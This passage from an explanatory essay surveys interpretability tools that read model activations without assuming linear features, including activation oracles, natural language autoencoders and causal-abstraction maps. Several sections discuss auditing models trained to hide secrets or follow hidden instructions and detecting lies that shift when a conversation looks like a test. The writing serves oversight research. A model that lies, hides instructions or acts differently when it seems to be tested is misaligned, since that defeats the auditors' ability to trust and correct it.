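Dictionaries would need a bigger change. One option is to make each entry a small block of directions. If a block has two perpendicular directions with coordinates a and b, training can penalise √(a² + b²) instead of a + b. The penalty is then the same at every point on a circle of radius 1, so splitting the circle into more entries doesn't lower it. But someone has to choose the block size, and blocks that are too small still split features, while blocks that are too large merge unrelated ones.

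Another option is to change how the dictionary reads an activation. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *From Flat to Hierarchical*, built a sparse autoencoder around matching pursuit, an older method from signal processing. A standard encoder reads all its entries at once. This one works in steps:

1. Take the dot product of the activation with every direction in the dictionary.
2. Pick the direction with the largest result and record that number as its strength.
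3. Subtract that direction, multiplied by its strength, from the activation.
4. Repeat with what is left.

Suppose "animal" has the direction (1, 0, 0), "dog" has (0, 1, 0) and "wolf" has (0, 0.8, 0.6). The directions for "dog" and "wolf" overlap because the animals are similar, and both are perpendicular to "animal". A text about a dog has the activation (2, 1, 0). Reading all three directions at once gives 2 for "animal", 1 for "dog" and 0.8 for "wolf", even though the text has no wolf. Matching pursuit picks "animal" first, which leaves (0, 1, 0), and then "dog", which leaves nothing, so the reading for "wolf" drops to zero.

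Each step is linear, but what remains after a step depends on which direction the encoder selected, so the whole procedure is nonlinear. It can therefore find features that can't be read with a single weighted sum. The probes that decoded the onion representations in small recurrent networks also worked by removing one token at a time.

Costa and colleagues compared matching pursuit with three other designs on artificial data with 20 concepts in a two-level tree. Two standard designs merged narrow concepts with the broader ones above them. A third, meant to encourage hierarchy, kept the levels apart but distorted the relations between concepts on the same level. Only matching pursuit recovered both the separation between levels and the relations within them, but it also did worse when concepts on the same level were very similar.

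They also trained dictionaries on CLIP, a model that represents images and captions in a shared space. Standard autoencoders mostly learned separate entries for images and for text, while many matching-pursuit entries responded to both. On CLIP and three other image models, matching pursuit explained more of the variance with the same number of active entries. The results for language models are preliminary.

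You can also run more steps after training. Extra steps never make the reconstruction worse, because each one lowers the squared error by the square of the strength it records. In the dog example, the squared error falls from 5 to 1 to 0. According to *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), TopK autoencoders often become unstable when run with many more active entries than in training.

Matching pursuit can't undo a bad early choice. If the dictionary contains a "red cube" entry halfway between "red" and "cube", the encoder will pick it whenever "red" and "cube" are equally strong, even if the model stores them separately. Costa and colleagues present the design as suited to hierarchies, not as better in general. Matching pursuit still rebuilds each activation as a sum of fixed directions, so it relaxes the assumption of linear accessibility but keeps additive linearity.

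### Asking another model what an activation means

If feature contributions don't add, a small nonlinear probe can still detect a property that researchers have labelled. So far, such probes have detected deception only modestly better than linear ones. They also can't find properties that nobody has labelled.

Language models can be more flexible readers. LatentQA, a method from 2024, trains a language model to take activations as input and answer questions about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained such models on a much wider range of questions. Their oracle is a copy of the model under study with some extra training. The question it receives contains placeholder tokens, and at each one the oracle adds an activation v to its own early-layer activation h:

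new h = h + ‖h‖ × v / ‖v‖.

The formula discards the length of v, so the oracle would miss anything the model stored only in an activation's overall length. Otherwise it doesn't require a feature to have any particular shape.

Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracles on about a million examples. These were questions about the instructions in a system prompt, yes/no questions about a text, and tasks in which the oracle predicted the words before or after the ones whose activations it received. They tested the oracles on models trained to keep secrets. In one test, a model gives hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier interpretability method. When a model followed a hidden instruction, the oracle identified it 59 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent. The oracles matched or beat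 every other method, including methods that only question the model, on three of four auditing tasks.

An oracle might succeed by recovering the input text and reasoning about it, without learning how the model processed it. Karvonen and colleagues tested for this using models trained on facts about fictional people. The input contained only a person's name, so the facts could come only from the model. Oracles for three open models answered about 14 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 5 per cent for models without the training. The oracles therefore recover some information beyond the input text, but not reliably.

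Activation oracles also answer when they should express uncertainty, because they were never trained to express it. In a safety-task test described in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026), about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check. Newer oracles receive activations from more of the model. One recipe in *Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) supplies activations from every layer of Qwen3.6-27B, while the original oracles received one layer at a time.

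### Descriptions that must rebuild the activation

Oracles learn from questions with known answers, which limits what they can learn about the inside of a model. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduces a training method that doesn't need such answers. One language model describes an activation in words, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The researchers train the two together to reduce the error in the rebuilt activation. Initial training on summaries of text lets the models explain 30 to 40 per cent of the variance in the activations, and full training raises this to 60 to 80 per cent.

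Anthropic used these autoencoders when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The autoencoders' descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as probably a native Russian speaker, often before the prompt gave any plausible clue. This lead, which a separate check confirmed, took the auditors to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language.

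The researchers also tested whether the descriptions capture something the model uses. In a description of Opus 4.6's activations as it wrote a couplet, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse", along with related words, and rebuilt activations from both versions. They then steered the model with the difference between the two, and it changed its rhyme about half the time. Steering relies on additivity, so this experiment partly depends on the linearity assumption that the method otherwise avoids.

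The descriptions often contain false details. For a text about Korean history, one description named a historical source that the text never mentioned. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trust broad themes more than specifics, especially themes that recur across neighbouring tokens. Their checks apply to claims about the text, and nobody can check a claim about what the model believes in the same way.

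A description can be good enough to reconstruct an activation and still contain false claims. In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a true description always reconstructed the activation better than descriptions of other activations did. But it did better than a copy of itself with one to four claims falsified only 56 to 64 per cent of the time, where chance would be 50 per cent. An auditor might care about just one claim, such as whether the model intends to deceive the user, and the training reward barely depends on whether that claim is true.

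A description can also score well by repeating the text. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested a version of the autoencoder that reads activations from 12 tokens at once. Its descriptions quoted 11 consecutive tokens of the text on average, compared with about 3 for the ordinary version. A model given only the last 12 tokens of the text explained 64 per cent of the variance. The autoencoder explained about 80 per cent, so a high score mostly shows that the description identifies the text.

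In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) tried to limit false claims by rewarding the describer according to the whole range of activations that fit its text. Suppose one description fits activations of 1 and −1 equally often, and another fits 0 three quarters of the time, and 2 and −2 an eighth of the time each. Both have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so a reward based on the single best guess doesn't distinguish them. In three families of models, the new reward slowed the growth of false claims without making the descriptions less useful.

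These autoencoders do seem to keep working after the original model is lightly fine-tuned. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied them to lightly fine-tuned versions of the model with little loss in explained variance.

Both oracles and autoencoders replace the assumption that features are linear directions with assumptions about the model that describes the activations. The auditor has to assume that the description contains what is in the activation, not plausible guesses that fill gaps, and that what matters can be put into words. If the describing model is a copy of the model under audit, it may also share that model's blind spots.

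### Dividing up the weights instead

Researchers could also stop dividing activations and divide the network's weights. Single neurons and attention heads are poor units for this, because, as Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out, each tends to respond to several unrelated things. Weight decomposition looks for better units by writing the weights as a sum of components, chosen so that the network needs only a few of them on any one input. For example, a layer with two inputs and two neurons might have these weights:

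| | Input 1 | Input 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Neuron 2 | 2 | −1 |

Both neurons mix the two inputs, but the weight matrix is the sum of one component that contains only the first column and another that contains only the second. When input 2 is zero, deleting the second component doesn't change the output. In a real network, the components wouldn't line up with columns, so finding them requires a search.

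The units are then pieces of computation, so it doesn't matter whether a piece represents its result as a line, a curve or some other shape. In principle, this could also expose some of the tacit knowledge Smith worried about, which is in the mechanisms rather than in any feature. Early versions in 2025 recovered the known mechanisms of toy networks, which is far less than auditing a frontier model would require.

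The new assumption is that the network's work divides into parts, only a few of which matter at a time. Any set of weights can be written as a sum in infinitely many ways, so the method also needs a rule for preferring simple components.

### A strong enough reader can find almost anything

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that testing whether the model uses what an unrestricted reader finds does little to prevent false readings.

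They study causal abstraction, a framework for testing whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. Take the sentence "Ann and Ben met, and Ben gave a drink to", which should continue with "Ann". An algorithm could record which of the two names comes up again and then answer with the other. To test whether a network does this, researchers proceed as follows:

1. They apply a reversible function, called an alignment map, which rewrites the network's activation in new coordinates.
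2. They replace some of those coordinates with the ones from a sentence in which the first name comes up again.
3. They convert the result back into an activation and run the rest of the network.
4. They check whether the answer changes to "Ben", as the algorithm predicts.

They train the map to make this work as often as possible. Most studies allow only linear maps, which amounts to assuming that the variable occupies a linear subspace. Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires that. Sutter and colleagues proved that, without it, some map makes any algorithm for the task fit the network perfectly, under five conditions:

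- The possible inputs can be listed one after another, as texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

The proof works because each activation identifies its input exactly, so the map can act as a lookup table. The map assigns each combination of swapped coordinates an activation that happens to produce the output the algorithm predicts. Infinitely many activations produce each output, so there are always enough to fill the table. Building such a map requires complete knowledge of the network and the inputs, so the theorem doesn't show that anyone could learn one from data.

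Sutter and colleagues trained maps to match an algorithm to Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. Nonlinear maps fitted the algorithm with 100 per cent accuracy even in models with random weights, which couldn't do the task. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes a network that solves the task. Linear maps came close to a perfect fit only in fully trained models, and their fit improved roughly as the models did.

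In another experiment, researchers trained small networks to follow one of two algorithms for a logic task, so they knew which algorithm each network used. In the layer where they had trained one network to store its intermediate results, linear maps fitted the correct algorithm perfectly and the wrong one about 75 per cent of the time. With nonlinear maps, the two algorithms fitted almost equally well.

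The dilemma in the paper's title is that researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that the network stores in another way, while those who allow any map learn almost nothing from a good fit. With a powerful enough map, an auditor could "find" an honesty variable that seems to control a model's answers even if the model has no such variable. Sutter and colleagues conclude that causal abstraction needs some assumption about how networks encode information. Linearity is a guess about how models work, but assuming it also guards against false findings like this one, so researchers who gave it up would need another safeguard.

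### Other ways to limit the reader

Testing a map on new cases helps if the map can't succeed on them by recalling its training examples. In their main experiment on names, Sutter and colleagues tested their maps on new sentences, but the names had also appeared in training. When they tested on different names, no map they tried fitted the untrained 410-million-parameter model. In the trained model, nonlinear maps still fitted perfectly and linear maps fitted fairly well. For deception, the equivalent would be to test on new kinds of lie and new settings, since a map might still rely on memorised examples when tested on new conversations from familiar scenarios.

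Researchers can also limit how complex the map may be. A nonlinear map with one or two layers was enough for the trained Pythia model, while the untrained model needed more. A fit with a simple map is therefore better evidence than a fit with a complex one, but nobody has a principled way to decide how complex is too complex. Sutter and colleagues found it intuitive that their results favour linear representations but said they couldn't justify this formally.

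Researchers had the same argument about probes several years earlier. One response was the control task, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed in 2019. It assigns each word a random label and trains the same kind of probe to predict those labels. The labels have nothing to do with what the model represents, so any success comes from the probe memorising words. Suppose a linear probe is 90 per cent accurate on the real task and 55 per cent on the control, while a nonlinear probe scores 96 and 92. The linear probe does 35 points better on the real task than on the control, and the nonlinear probe only 4 points better, so the nonlinear probe's higher accuracy is weaker evidence about the model.

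As a control for a deception probe, researchers could assign random labels to whole scenarios. For an oracle, a suitable control is a language model that receives the same text and question but no activations. If this model answers as well as the oracle, the activations added nothing.

Controls measure how much a probe can memorise, but they don't show how complex it should be, and a nonlinear feature may need a complex probe. Sutter and colleagues note that the debate about probes never settled how much complexity is appropriate.

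### Tests that could reveal a failure early

Developers could check whether linearity holds before their tools fail in use by running the following tests on each new model, starting with features whose values they know. The results would also begin to show how linearity changes with model size, which nobody has measured directly.

Researchers should compare linear and nonlinear readers, giving both the same activations, tokens and training examples, and choosing their sizes so that they do about equally well on a control task. Lee and colleagues point out that studies that test only linear methods can't rule out that a nonlinear one would have worked better. If the nonlinear reader's advantage persists with more training data and in new settings, it is evidence against linear accessibility, but not against additivity.

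**Look for structure in the autoencoder's error.** Part of the error in Gemma 2 stayed the same size as dictionaries grew. What removes such an error says something about its cause:

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| A larger ordinary dictionary removes the error | Rare features, or curves that need more entries |
| Matching pursuit removes it and a larger ordinary dictionary doesn't | Features that add but that no single weighted sum can read |
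| Neither removes it, and a nonlinear reader finds a known feature in it | Possibly contributions that don't add |

Only the last result would be evidence against additivity, and even then, training may have produced a poor dictionary. Researchers could check for this by running the same autoencoder on artificial data built to be linear.

**Steering tests should vary the vector's strength.** If scaling a contribution changes only its intensity, a vector at half strength should produce a weaker version of its full effect. An effect that reverses or becomes a different behaviour as the strength increases is evidence against additive linearity. The onion representation would fail in this way. Very strong steering and later layers can also distort the effect, so researchers should keep activations within their normal range. They should also check whether weak and strong natural examples of the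 feature lie along the same line in the layer where they add the vector.

**Check whether directions transfer between contexts.** This is the most direct test of whether contributions add. Suppose researchers record the average activation when a model tells the truth or lies, in conversations that do or don't look like a test. If the contributions add, lying shifts the activation by the same amount in both kinds of conversation, so

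(lie, test) − (truth, test) = (lie, no test) − (truth, no test).

If the first shift is (2, 0) and the second is (0.5, 1), the effects of lying and looking like a test interact. A single result like this could come from the choice of examples, for instance if the model tells different kinds of lies in contexts that look like tests. Earlier results also depended on the examples used. Lee and colleagues cite word vectors that solved 75 per cent of the analogies in one collection and under 30 per cent in a larger one. The evidence against additivity would be much stronger if the shifts differed across many matched contexts by more than they vary between random samples from one context.

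If the shifts fall into a few groups, developers can train a probe for each group and detect which group applies. But if every new context brings a new direction, no collection of linear probes will cover untested contexts, and a monitor would have to rely on one of the more powerful readers and the controls that go with it.
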